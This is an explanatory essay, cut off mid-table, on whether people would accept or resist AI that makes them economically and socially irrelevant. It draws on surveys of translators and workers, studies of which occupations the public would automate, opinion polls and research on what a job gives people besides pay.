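# Would people accept or resist AI that makes them economically and socially irrelevant?

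## What irrelevance means, and what counts as accepting it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do all the work that people now do for pay, and do it better or more cheaply. It could also supply much of the company, advice and culture that people now get from one another. Some expect people to accept this, because each step brings a cheaper service or saves an hour, and nobody loses much on any one day. Others expect people to resist, because a job provides status and purpose as well as a wage, and workers have fought machines before over far less. No society has ever lived in this condition, so both sides rely on partial evidence from polls, experiments, thought experiments and the history of earlier machines. They also mean different things by "accept". In ordinary speech, the word covers both people who are delighted with a change and people who have given up objecting to it, and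 a forecast of acceptance that counts both can hardly turn out wrong.

### Two kinds of irrelevance

People are economically irrelevant when almost nobody would pay for human labour because machines do the same work better or more cheaply. They are socially irrelevant when others no longer need their company, care, advice or creative work because machines supply these things.

Whether a machine does "the same work" depends on what buyers want as well as on which tasks it can perform. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argues that AI can be capable of many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation. Customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to hold accountable, and lower prices may raise demand enough to keep people employed. OpenAI sells AI systems and has reason to like this argument, but the logic holds. If a patient wants a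 human nurse, a machine that performs every procedure flawlessly is not yet doing the same work. People therefore become economically irrelevant only if machines are capable enough and buyers also stop caring who or what did the job.

Unemployment is milder than economic irrelevance. An unemployed person is looking for work in an economy that still buys labour, and can wait for a recovery or move to a trade that machines haven't taken over. Under economic irrelevance, no such trade exists. Irrelevance also differs from poverty, because people without wages can get money from other sources. Loss of political power is a third distinct condition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses "disempowered" for people who can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and describes a version in which people stay rich while gradually losing their influence.

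These conditions do not always occur together. A pensioner with a large portfolio does no paid work, yet she is not poor, her vote counts as much as anyone's, and her grandchildren want her company. A man who looks after his disabled brother earns nothing and may be very poor, but his brother could not get through a day without him. His work also has economic value, since somebody would have to pay a replacement if he stopped. A citizen of an oil state who lives on a share of the revenue has an income that does not depend on his labour. The dividend alone does not give him a say in how the state spends the rest, which depends on its constitution. Someone who labels images at night for a good wage, but lives alone and has nobody who would miss her, is useful to the economy and close to irrelevant socially.

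"Irrelevant" need not mean destitute, idle or oppressed. This matters because a person might put up with losing their job if they kept their income, but refuse to lose both.

### How much of this has already happened

AI has come part of the way towards making people economically irrelevant. On a test called the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI system's work on real freelance commissions, such as animated advertisements and floor plans, with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of projects on which the best system matched or beat the professional rose from 2.5% when the index appeared to 15.8% less than a year later. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems everyday tasks from their own employer, the research group Epoch AI, and the leading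 systems scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) then tried six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Higher scores on such tests would still not show that AI can do a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained to represent one, as Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. Few workers report losing a job to AI so far. In a poll of 1,250 employed American adults covering 2023 to 2026, about 3% said they had lost one and 6% said they had landed a role that AI had created, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). The true share of job losses is probably higher, because the poll missed anyone who lost a job and found no other. Far more workers use AI than have been replaced by it.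 On the freelancing site Fiverr, 76% of freelancers already work with AI tools, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese review of data from such platforms. Many people therefore already face the choice of whether to use a machine that competes with their own trade, though a world without paid work remains hypothetical.

### Four responses, and one translator

Translation is a good trade for studying how people respond, because machines entered it early. The data firm Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million projects posted on Upwork, another freelancing site, in 2025, and Huxiu reports that it found a 20% fall for translation. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) cites Peng Tianyang, who heads a school of translation in Beijing, as saying that technology alone now completes nearly 30% of translation tasks in China, and that people correct machine drafts for about another 40%.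 Peng adds that no reputable publisher prints a raw machine translation.

Suppose a freelancer translates manuals and contracts into French for three agencies. The agencies start running every text through AI and offer her post-editing (correcting the AI's draft) at a lower rate per word.

She *endorses* the change if she judges it good and wants it. Perhaps drafting bored her, and now she gets through twice as much work and finishes at four. The test is whether she would say no if the agencies offered her the old arrangement back at the old rate.

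She *acquiesces* if she dislikes post-editing but takes the work anyway, because she would otherwise lose the client or because refusing seems useless. If she were offered the old arrangement, she would return to it the same day. From outside, her working week looks the same as that of the woman who loves post-editing.

Now suppose that the agencies' own customers begin pasting their manuals into a chatbot. Nobody offers the translator anything she could turn down. She is *unable to refuse*, because nothing she could do would keep the work. Freelancers are especially exposed to this. A company that automates has to cut its hiring or lay people off, whereas a client who no longer needs a freelancer, as Huxiu notes, just stops placing orders. She may be furious or relieved, since inability to refuse describes only her situation. It can be hard to distinguish from acquiescence, because people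 can be wrong about whether refusing is useless. If a thousand translators each believe that refusing would change nothing, and so never try, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had all refused.

She *resists* if she acts to stop, slow or reshape the change. She might join colleagues in refusing all post-editing below a floor price, or campaign for a law that requires a certified human to sign legal translations. Her purpose matters as well as her conduct. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of French translators in which 57% said they refused post-editing, because they found it uninteresting or badly paid. Some of them may have wanted to hold back machine translation. But freelancers have always declined dull, badly paid work, and many of these translators would presumably have accepted post-editing at a better rate.

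Real translators do not divide neatly into those who accept AI and those who resist it. When Bowker and Rodrigues asked members of Quebec's professional association how they felt about AI in translation, 44% of 307 respondents had mixed feelings, over a quarter felt positive and just over 20% felt negative. Of the 197 who answered a later question, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. To sustain their careers, respondents mostly specialised or took more training, and they mentioned collaborating with other translators less often. That looks like a good deal of acquiescence and little resistance. But the sample is skewed towards people who have stayed in the profession, since nearly half of those who gave their experience had at least 21 years of it, and anyone AI had already driven out had probably left the mailing list.

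Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), a portrait of four Chinese translators, includes one who comes close to endorsement. Anna runs a company that specialises in medical translation, earns well, and calls AI an efficiency tool. She also thinks it cannot replace people in confidential meetings or in those with a lot of live exchange. She approves of a machine that leaves her necessary, which tells us little about how she would feel about one that could also handle those meetings. Much of the enthusiasm for AI among working people is probably like Anna's, and it would be a mistake to count it as enthusiasm for irrelevance. Tianyi, a gifted younger interpreter, moved into another line of work and regrets losing a personal dream because of where the industry was heading.

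### What people say and what they do

Evidence about these responses comes from what people say in polls and interviews, and from what they do, such as what they buy, how many hours they use AI, how they vote and whether they strike. What people say often differs from what they do. For example, someone can tell a pollster that no machine should give medical advice and then ask a chatbot about a rash that evening.

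Economists tend to infer what people prefer from what they choose rather than what they say, because choosing means giving something up. The inference is only as good as the alternatives people have. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* reports on a survey of 114 members of a Belgian translators' federation. Just over a third had lost turnover in 2024, partly because clients were switching to AI, and 85% used AI themselves. Some of those users no doubt like the tools, while others will have adopted them to keep up with colleagues who had. A count of users doesn't distinguish endorsement from acquiescence, so rising use of AI is weak evidence that people approve of where it leads.

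People's answers to questions can be unreliable, because a brave answer has no consequences for them and they may never have thought about the matter before. But researchers can ask about options that the market doesn't offer. For example, nobody can buy a world without AI translation, so sales figures don't show how many people would prefer one. To find out, a researcher has to ask people or run an experiment that actually offers something like that option.

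### What each person chooses and what everyone chooses

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran such an experiment on social media, with more than 1,000 American college students and real money. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which on the usual reading means that the students valued the apps highly. The researchers then asked about having all participating students at the university, themselves included, deactivate together. On average, users were willing to pay $28 for this to happen with TikTok and $10 with Instagram. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed.

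The same procedure gave a clearly positive value for map and navigation apps, so the students were not confused or simply venting dislike of technology companies. When the researchers asked why they kept using apps they would rather see gone, the most common reason was fear of missing out. The students would rather have TikTok than be the only one without it, but they would most like nobody to have it. The evidence is limited to students and a four-week period, and participants put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would go ahead at only about 45%. But those who thought it more likely valued the product's existence even lower, which suggests that doubt about the deactivation made the measured effect smaller.

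The same structure can arise at work, with money in place of companionship. Suppose the French translator and her colleagues each earn $50,000 a year before AI. The figures in this example are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| Her income | No colleague uses AI | All colleagues use AI |
|---|---|---|
| She uses AI | 60 | 40 |
| She does not | 50 | 25 |

If she alone adopts the tool, she outproduces the rest and earns 60. Once everyone has it, clients bargain the rates down and each earns 40, while a lone holdout, who is slower and more expensive, earns 25. She gains by adopting whatever the others do, and the same is true of each of them, so they all adopt and end up at 40. They would all have voted for a binding agreement not to use the tool, which would have kept them at 50. This pattern arises when using a product is better than being the only one without it, but worse than the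 product not existing at all.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) derives a similar trap for AI use in general. In the model, each person gains in the short term by handing tasks to AI, but widespread use degrades the AI systems themselves (model collapse) and collective welfare falls. This theoretical result depends on AI getting worse as more people rely on it. The translators' trap does not require that decline and becomes more severe as the tools improve.

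Whether people would vote to accept a machine that replaces workers depends on who votes. When a machine replaces translators, they lose income but their clients save money, and more people read manuals than translate them. A whole society might well choose a technology that ruins one trade, and judge itself better off. Economic irrelevance would change this, because nearly every customer would also be a displaced worker, and cheap services are little use to someone with no income. The vote would then depend heavily on who owned the machines and how widely the owners had to share their earnings.

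## What people object to when they are asked

People may object to AI in a role because they think it would do the job badly (a performance-based objection) or because they think a person should do the job, however well the AI would do it (a principle-based objection). For example, a mother who turns down a robot nanny might think it would fail to notice a toddler choking, or she might think that people should bring up children. A poll that asks only whether she approves of robot nannies can't distinguish these objections, because she would answer "no" in either case.

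Each better model removes some objections based on performance, but objections based on principle remain however much AI improves. If most opposition is about performance, current polls overstate future resistance.

Fear for jobs fits this scheme awkwardly. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that he can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. He worries that the trucks will work, and better ones would worry him more, so by definition his objection isn't performance-based. But he need not see anything wrong with a machine at the wheel, and another good job or a secure income might satisfy him. Principle-based opposition therefore includes concern for the person who used to fill a role, which compensation might settle, as well as moral aversion to a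 machine in that role, which compensation doesn't address.

### Which jobs Americans would hand over

For *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults to separate objections to AI's performance from objections on principle. Each participant rated a sample from a list of 940 occupations twice, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The first rating assumed AI as it is now, and the second assumed an AI that does the job better than people and costs less. Only the AI's quality and price change between the two ratings, so any rise in support measures how much of the opposition was about performance. The paper's abstract, as reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), gives a total of 23,570 ratings. That works out to ten per participant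 and about 25 per occupation, which is enough to show a broad pattern but too few to place any single occupation precisely.

The public supported automating 30% of occupations with present AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. Support for AI that assists a human worker barely changed, rising from 94% to nearly 96%.

Friis and Riley also built a seven-point scale of moral repugnance, the sense that using AI in a role is wrong whatever the benefits. The scale covers human dignity, betrayal and absolute prohibitions. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. File clerks scored lowest at 2.17. People oppose automating about 12% of occupations however well AI performs, because they find it repugnant.

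Beyond that 12%, people stayed ambivalent about nearly 42% of occupations, even with the flawless machine, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article on the study from a Shanghai university's site. These occupations include nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers. Few people would call a robot baker an outrage, so the ambivalence there must come from something milder than repugnance, perhaps a preference for bread made by a person.

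Having a machine do an athlete's job scored 5.52 on the repugnance scale. Part of what looks like moral objection may be a view about what the product is. Spectators pay to watch a person run, much as some patients want a human nurse, and it doesn't offend them that motorcycles are faster than sprinters.

All these percentages count occupations, and a rare occupation counts as much as a common one. Support for automating 58% of occupations therefore does not mean that 58% of people are in favour or that 58% of jobs are involved. Cashiers, who vastly outnumber transportation planners, fall in what Friis and Riley call a "latent" zone, where people would accept automation that AI cannot yet deliver. School psychologists and fraud examiners are in a "moral friction" zone, where AI is capable but people reject it. The occupations that the public resists automating employ disproportionately many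 White workers and women. They also tend to pay more, so a law that followed public feeling would protect many people who are already fairly well off.

### What an imagined machine can show

Friis and Riley infer that resistance will fade for most occupations as AI improves. But their participants had to assume that the AI was better than a human. Real products come with no such guarantee, so people will keep doubting them for some time after they have overtaken humans, and acceptance may stay well below 58% in the meantime.

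Disbelief can also distort the answers of those who said no. Someone told to imagine a flawless robot nanny may still picture one that makes mistakes, and object to that. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 86% of survey respondents who judged a childcare robot called it risky. Some of the apparently immovable 12% may therefore reflect doubts about performance that the wording failed to remove, and years of safe use could weaken those doubts.

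The participants were also mostly judging the automation of other people's jobs, and the survey did not ask whether they would be comfortable with the automation of their own. Riley makes this point in the SUFE article, saying that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening". The 58% figure is therefore best read as the absence of a moral barrier, and is weak evidence that the participants would tolerate losing their own jobs.

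An average over participants doesn't show whether the same people object every time. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, suggests that they do. Across its two studies, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. Attitudes to four different applications were correlated closely enough for a single underlying factor to explain them. If so, a committed minority objects to AI nearly everywhere, but each occupation's average mostly reflects the majority, who object to little. Such a minority can matter a great deal in politics, and a count of occupations would not reveal it.

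How stubborn people appear depends on how they are asked. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, showed 197 people descriptions of AI systems, asked whether each should be developed, and then had them complete a sentence about what would change their answer. Almost nobody said that nothing would. But completing a sentence encourages people to name something, whereas asking them directly whether proof of benefits would change their minds lets them say no. People's actual stubbornness probably lies between the two results.

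*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in May, that would come closer to a real choice. About 1,500 American adults will state the smallest improvement in performance, equal treatment or cost that would win their support for AI in roles such as judging. They will then make a donation decision with something at stake.

### Approving each job and approving all of them

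Friis and Riley's participants rated occupations one at a time, and nobody asked them to imagine a country in which all 58% had been automated. Their answers don't show whether they would accept that. Suppose a country has ten occupations of equal size, and a voter would approve the automation of any one of them because the people who lose their jobs can move to the other nine. If asked about each in turn, she would say yes ten times without approving the automation of all ten, because her reason each time depends on the other occupations surviving.

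People respond less favourably to questions that name no occupation. Eriksson and colleagues asked people to rate "replacing a human worker because an AI performs the job more efficiently" on a scale from 1, completely unacceptable, to 7, completely acceptable. The average was 3.68, slightly below the midpoint of 4. In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported by Fortune, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workers. The same public could easily give all these answers, since people can think that a machine may as well do the filing and also that the government should not let work disappear.

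So the 58% does not show that people would accept economic irrelevance. It does undermine the popular argument that people will defend human work as such, because Americans asked about particular jobs defend rather few of them on principle.

### What workers want for themselves

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations to build WORKBank, a database covering 844 tasks that people do on computers. Each worker first talked through their job in a short recorded interview, then considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether losing it would endanger their employment. After that, they rated how much they would want an AI to do the whole task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

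The average answer was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed and tasks whose loss they thought might put them out of work, though both correlations were modest (-0.28 and -0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One worker in that sector wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added "No content creation."

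In 69% of the favourable answers, workers said automation would free their time for high-value work, which was the most common reason they gave. This benefit depends on high-value work still existing and still being theirs to do. Their reason supports handing over the dull part of a job in order to keep the rest. The French translator from the last section might gladly let AI compile her glossaries for that reason, but be appalled if it also took her contracts.

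Shao and colleagues also asked how much human involvement each task should have. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Experts judged that AI could do most of the tasks on its own in 16 occupations, including computer programming and proofreading. Those judgments date from the first half of 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the gap between the human involvement workers want and what employers technically need has presumably widened.

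In the interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared that it would replace them, and 16.3% objected that it lacks human qualities. Objections to AI's performance were again the most common. But as the researchers acknowledge, workers who suspect that their employer might see their answers have a reason to sound agreeable. If they did so, fear of replacement would look rarer than it is.

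### What makes a use of AI seem wrong

Friis and Riley show where people draw the line, and Eriksson and colleagues offer an explanation. Eriksson and colleagues listed 100 ways to use or treat AI and gave twelve to each of 589 American participants. For each one, participants ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability) and then rated how acceptable it was.

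| Use of AI | Acceptability, 1 to 7 | Risky | Beneficial | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that cares for children | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 78% |
| Romantic relationship with a robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 97% |
| Robot that cares for an elderly parent | 2.82 | 68% | 43% | 55% |
| AI psychologist as main source of support | 3.14 | 81% | 35% | 42% |
| Replacing a worker with more efficient AI | 3.68 | 35% | 63% | 40% |
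| Emotional support from AI in a crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 62% | 58% |

People rate the childcare robot and the robot lover equally low, but for different reasons. They consider the childcare robot both dangerous and unnatural, so improving it might raise its rating somewhat. Fewer than half consider the robot lover dangerous, but nearly all consider it unnatural, and better engineering can't do much about that. Still, people can accept a use of AI that seems unnatural. A majority considers emotional support from AI unnatural, yet rates it as acceptable on average, apparently because most people see a benefit.

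Across all 100 uses, the five qualities together predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70%, so people are weighing more than risk and benefit. The 91% somewhat overstates the theory's success, because the same people ticked the qualities and gave the ratings, and someone who dislikes a use may tick "risky" to justify the dislike. When the researchers built measures that gave equal weight to those who accepted a use and those who rejected it, the figure fell to 47%, which is still substantial for only five qualities.

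Benefit mattered more when people judged their own use of AI than when they judged an organisation's. For personal uses, it was the strongest of the five predictors. For organisational uses, it had no statistically clear effect after controlling for the other four, while unnaturalness, dishonesty, risk and lost accountability all lowered the ratings. People seem willing to excuse problems in their own use of AI for the sake of the benefit that they would not excuse in a company's.

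In a survey by Mun and colleagues that asked people to write down their reasons, an AI that teaches primary school was the only system that more people opposed developing than supported. It also drew the most rule-based reasoning (30% of rationales), such as the claim that "a human touch is 100% necessary". IT support, the most popular professional role, drew cost-benefit reasoning in 91% of cases. For AI in professional roles, 51% of the conditions that people said would change their minds concerned effects on society, including job losses, and 46% concerned how well the system worked. One participant would turn against an AI lawyer if "it puts too many human lawyers out of work". Like Theusch, this person does not object to the machine's competence. People with this kind of objection, who may be numerous, do not fit easily into the split between performance and repugnance.

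### American opinion in 2026

The studies described so far recruited participants to fit quotas or through online platforms that anyone can join. General opinion polls with random samples represent the whole public more reliably, though their questions are vaguer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five such polls and excluded all polls from opt-in panels because these can give very inaccurate results. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but the Pew Research Center found 3% with a random sample. The table adds the Associated Press and NORC poll to his five.

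| Pollster | Fieldwork in 2026 and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March, 1,397 adults | 55% expect more harm than good, 34% more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May, 3,270 | 9% chose the positive answer; a middle answer was on offer |
| Pew | June, 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% both equally |
| Annenberg | June and July, 1,320 | More negative answers than positive |
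| Ipsos | October, 2,545 | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |
| AP-NORC | Published in October | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Question wording changes the share of people who are positive about AI far more than the share who are negative. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer and found 9% positive, while Quinnipiac asked people to choose between harm and good and found 34%. The negative share hardly differs between Pew and Quinnipiac. Apparently, many Americans who would choose a middle answer will call AI good on balance when they aren't offered one. The questions are not identical, since being excited about AI is different from predicting whether it will do harm, but none of them found a majority in favour.

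Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the trend. The share more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since. The share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9% over the five years. As Roser points out, the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, so some of the change since then may come from the wording.

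Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but younger adults have become more concerned and older adults less. Among adults under 30, concern fell slightly to 39% in 2024 and then rose to 55%. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Americans have also become more pessimistic about work, with 71% now expecting AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years ago. Only 5% expect more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among under-30s, from 61% to 73%. They have most of their working lives ahead of them, so this looks more like a judgment about their prospects than a general dislike of new things.

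Americans would like to slow AI's development but not stop it, according to *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that people were generally open to AI for administrative and medical tasks if a human reviews its work. Still, 60% were uncomfortable with its use for things like diagnosis and treatment, and about half thought it would harm the relationship between patient and doctor. The wish for human review is hard to classify because people can have different reasons for it. Those who want a doctor to catch the AI's errors will lose that reason once the doctor catches none or adds her own, but those who want a person to answer for the decision will still have theirs.

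### Using AI and disliking it

Quinnipiac's March poll found that Americans are using AI more while thinking worse of it. The pattern is especially clear among young adults. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that they are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Most of them use chatbots, and they are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as that they help it. Similarly, half of graduates use AI tools regularly, yet graduates are the group most worried about losing jobs to AI, according to *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* (da Costa), which covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people.

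Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI judged its uses more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22). For almost every use on the list, people with more experience of that use were also more accepting of it. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which acceptable uses spread, people get used to them, and acceptance grows. Pew's trend is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this loop, because Americans have had several years to get used to chatbots and the share who are excited has halved.

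Both findings can be true at once. Suppose that in the first year 30% of people use AI, and 60% of users and 30% of non-users approve of it. Overall approval is 39%. A few years later 70% use it, but approval has fallen to 40% among users and 10% among non-users, so overall approval is 31%. Users approve of AI more than non-users do in both years, even though overall approval falls as use grows. The later users may be reluctant ones who joined because their employer or classmates did, which would put them in the same trap as the students on TikTok.

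Using AI can also strengthen the objection that remains however well it performs. A paralegal who finds that a chatbot drafts a decent contract loses her performance-based objection, as Friis and Riley would predict, but worries more than before about her own future. This would explain why graduates, whose work chatbots do best, both use them and fear them.

### Where opinion is more favourable

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. A Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 found that in the median country 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned, a level that only Italy matched, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The figure was 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries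 again found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, according to Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). It also found that more people expect AI to cause job loss than growth.

Nigeria had the highest net share of people expecting AI to be good for society in a survey described by GZERO Media (2026), followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. People in these countries often expect AI to bring growth and wider access to opportunities. A country where doctors and lawyers are scarce has more to gain from AI that can advise people, and fewer comfortable office jobs to lose. But South Korea is rich and also relaxed about AI, so income cannot be the whole explanation. Like Anna, the medical translator, these people are hopeful about AI but probably do not want it to make them irrelevant.

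*What do people think about AI replacing human jobs?*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a study of 20 countries with 500 respondents in each. People in nearly every country feared AI most in the role of judge, although overall levels of fear varied widely and were lowest in Japan, Turkey and China. The Americans Friis and Riley surveyed put administrative law judges fourth on the repugnance scale, just behind family therapists.

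## Being needed, and whether money could replace it

Some people who fear AI for what it will do to their jobs, perhaps including the truck driver Ron Theusch, might stop objecting if somebody guaranteed them a good income. A common argument extends that hope to a whole society without paid work:

1. People work for the income.
2. When machines take the jobs, somebody will replace that income, in full and for good.
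3. Whatever else a job gives people, they can find elsewhere or do without.
4. People who end up no worse off will accept economic irrelevance.

Economists often assume that people work for the income. The law professor Eric Posner explains in a 2024 article for Diplomatic Courier that their models treat work as a burden people accept in exchange for a wage, which implies that money alone can compensate someone who loses a job.

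Whether people would receive the money depends on politics. Posner is fairly hopeful, because AI that could replace everyone would create so much wealth that its owners might hardly miss a share of it, and because the people it displaced would include many educated, politically active professionals who would demand one. But that share might not fully replace their lost income. A flat payment that kept a cashier comfortable would still be a steep pay cut for a pilot, and the government could later reduce it.

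Even if everyone got their old salary for life, whether they accepted irrelevance would depend on what else they had been getting from work.

### What a job gives besides pay

The classic evidence that a job provides more than a wage comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a single textile factory until it closed during the Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the early 1930s. After the closure, the villagers had much more free time but did less than before. They borrowed fewer library books, and the men, who had nowhere they needed to be, walked slowly down the main street and stopped often.

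Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory. People take a job for the wage, but employment also gives them a timetable, regular contact with people outside the family, a part in some purpose larger than their own, a status, and a reason to be active. A club or a church can provide some of these, but Jahoda thought only employment provided all of them to so many people, because people had to work to earn a living. If she was right, free time and hobbies may be a poor substitute for a job, because hobbies are optional.

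The Marienthal study can't show whether money could replace being needed, because the villagers lost their wages along with their work. Their unemployment benefit was a fraction of their old pay, and for some it had run out. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) quote a woman there who longed to return to the factory and said "It's not only for the money". But hunger and worry could explain much of what Jahoda's team saw.

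Hussam and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that held the money constant. They randomly assigned 745 adult Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, living in camps in Bangladesh where the law bars them from formal jobs, to three groups. For eight weeks, one group received about 450 taka ($5.30) a week for answering a short survey, enough to at least double what a person could normally consume. A second group earned the same amount by working three days a week. Four times each working day, they walked around their part of the camp and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in total. A control group received 50 taka a week for the survey.

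The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index of well-being. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. Work reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a year of weekly counselling for refugees in the same camps. The workers seem to have known that the job was helping them. When the researchers offered an extra week of work, about 70% were willing to do it unpaid, and about 55% chose unpaid work over receiving 200 taka, roughly the average participant's savings, for answering a brief survey.

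It is less clear which part of the job helped. In Jahoda's theory, company and a timetable should help, but Hussam and colleagues found little sign that either did. Workers randomly chosen to get a calendar of their working days in advance felt no better than the others. The job added few conversations to the day, and people who had been idle the longest each day did not gain more. How valuable people felt to their families did change. Compared with men in the control group, men who worked ranked themselves higher in the family, and men who received only cash ranked themselves lower. Women ranked themselves higher whether they received work or only cash. The researchers did not vary most of these features at random, so they can't rule out any explanation, but the pattern suggests that the men valued being providers.

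That counts against the idea that money could replace a job, because a payment from the state doesn't make anyone a provider. But the men's pride also depended on the custom that men should earn, which might fade if nobody earned. The setting was also extreme. Nearly four in five participants met the threshold for depression at the start, they had little else to do, and the job was part-time and undemanding. Someone with friends and hobbies would probably lose less by not having a job.

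### Losing a job to a machine

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) examines whether losing a job to a machine is easier to bear than losing it to another person, such as a younger colleague or a cheaper worker abroad.

Researchers asked people to imagine a company replacing its staff with either new workers or robots, Reynolds (2019) reports in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*. Among those who imagined watching from outside, 67% preferred that the company hire people, compared with only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job. The researchers also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers, a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon. They too preferred to be replaced by robots rather than by other people, according to Big Think.

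The explanation Granulo and colleagues found is that losing a job to another person damages a worker's sense of worth more than losing it to a robot. If another welder gets my job, the company has judged that welder better or cheaper than me. People don't seem to compare themselves with robots in the same way. But according to the Rotterdam School of Management, they did consider robots the bigger threat to their economic future, apparently because a robot's advantage looks permanent and suggests that their own skills are obsolete.

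If losing a job to a machine hurts people's finances more and their pride less than losing it to another person, then money can repair more of the damage, which strengthens the case for compensation. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, suggests that employee representatives may object less to automation than to outsourcing, according to the Technical University of Munich (2019).

However, the participants in 2019 were thinking of robots and software that few people would have seen as rivals, and losing a job to an AI that writes a better condolence letter may hurt more. They also imagined losing one job in an economy full of others. And the outsiders' answers matter for politics, because most of the jobs at stake in any election belong to other people, so a voter who would rather lose her own job to a robot than to another person might still vote to protect her neighbours' jobs from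 robots.

### What people would take to leave their jobs

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) tries to measure how much money people would need in place of a job. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The survey was online, so the Indian respondents were mostly urban graduates. Julian Jacobs is at Oxford and Google DeepMind, an AI developer that supported the survey.

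Most respondents (81%) were satisfied with their jobs. Jacobs asked workers to rate the importance of nine features of work, and used eight of these ratings to sort the workers into four profiles. Transactional workers most valued pay and benefits, while intrinsic workers most valued purpose, learning or contributing to society. Community workers most valued belonging and company, and status-driven workers most valued recognition.

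He then asked each worker whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income worth 60% of their current salary, while keeping benefits such as healthcare and pension. If they refused, he raised the offer ten percentage points at a time, up to 120%. He separately asked what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income, and let them choose several activities.

| Profile | Share of classified workers | Median offer needed to quit | Refused even 120% | Would volunteer or care for others | Would seek paid work or start a business |
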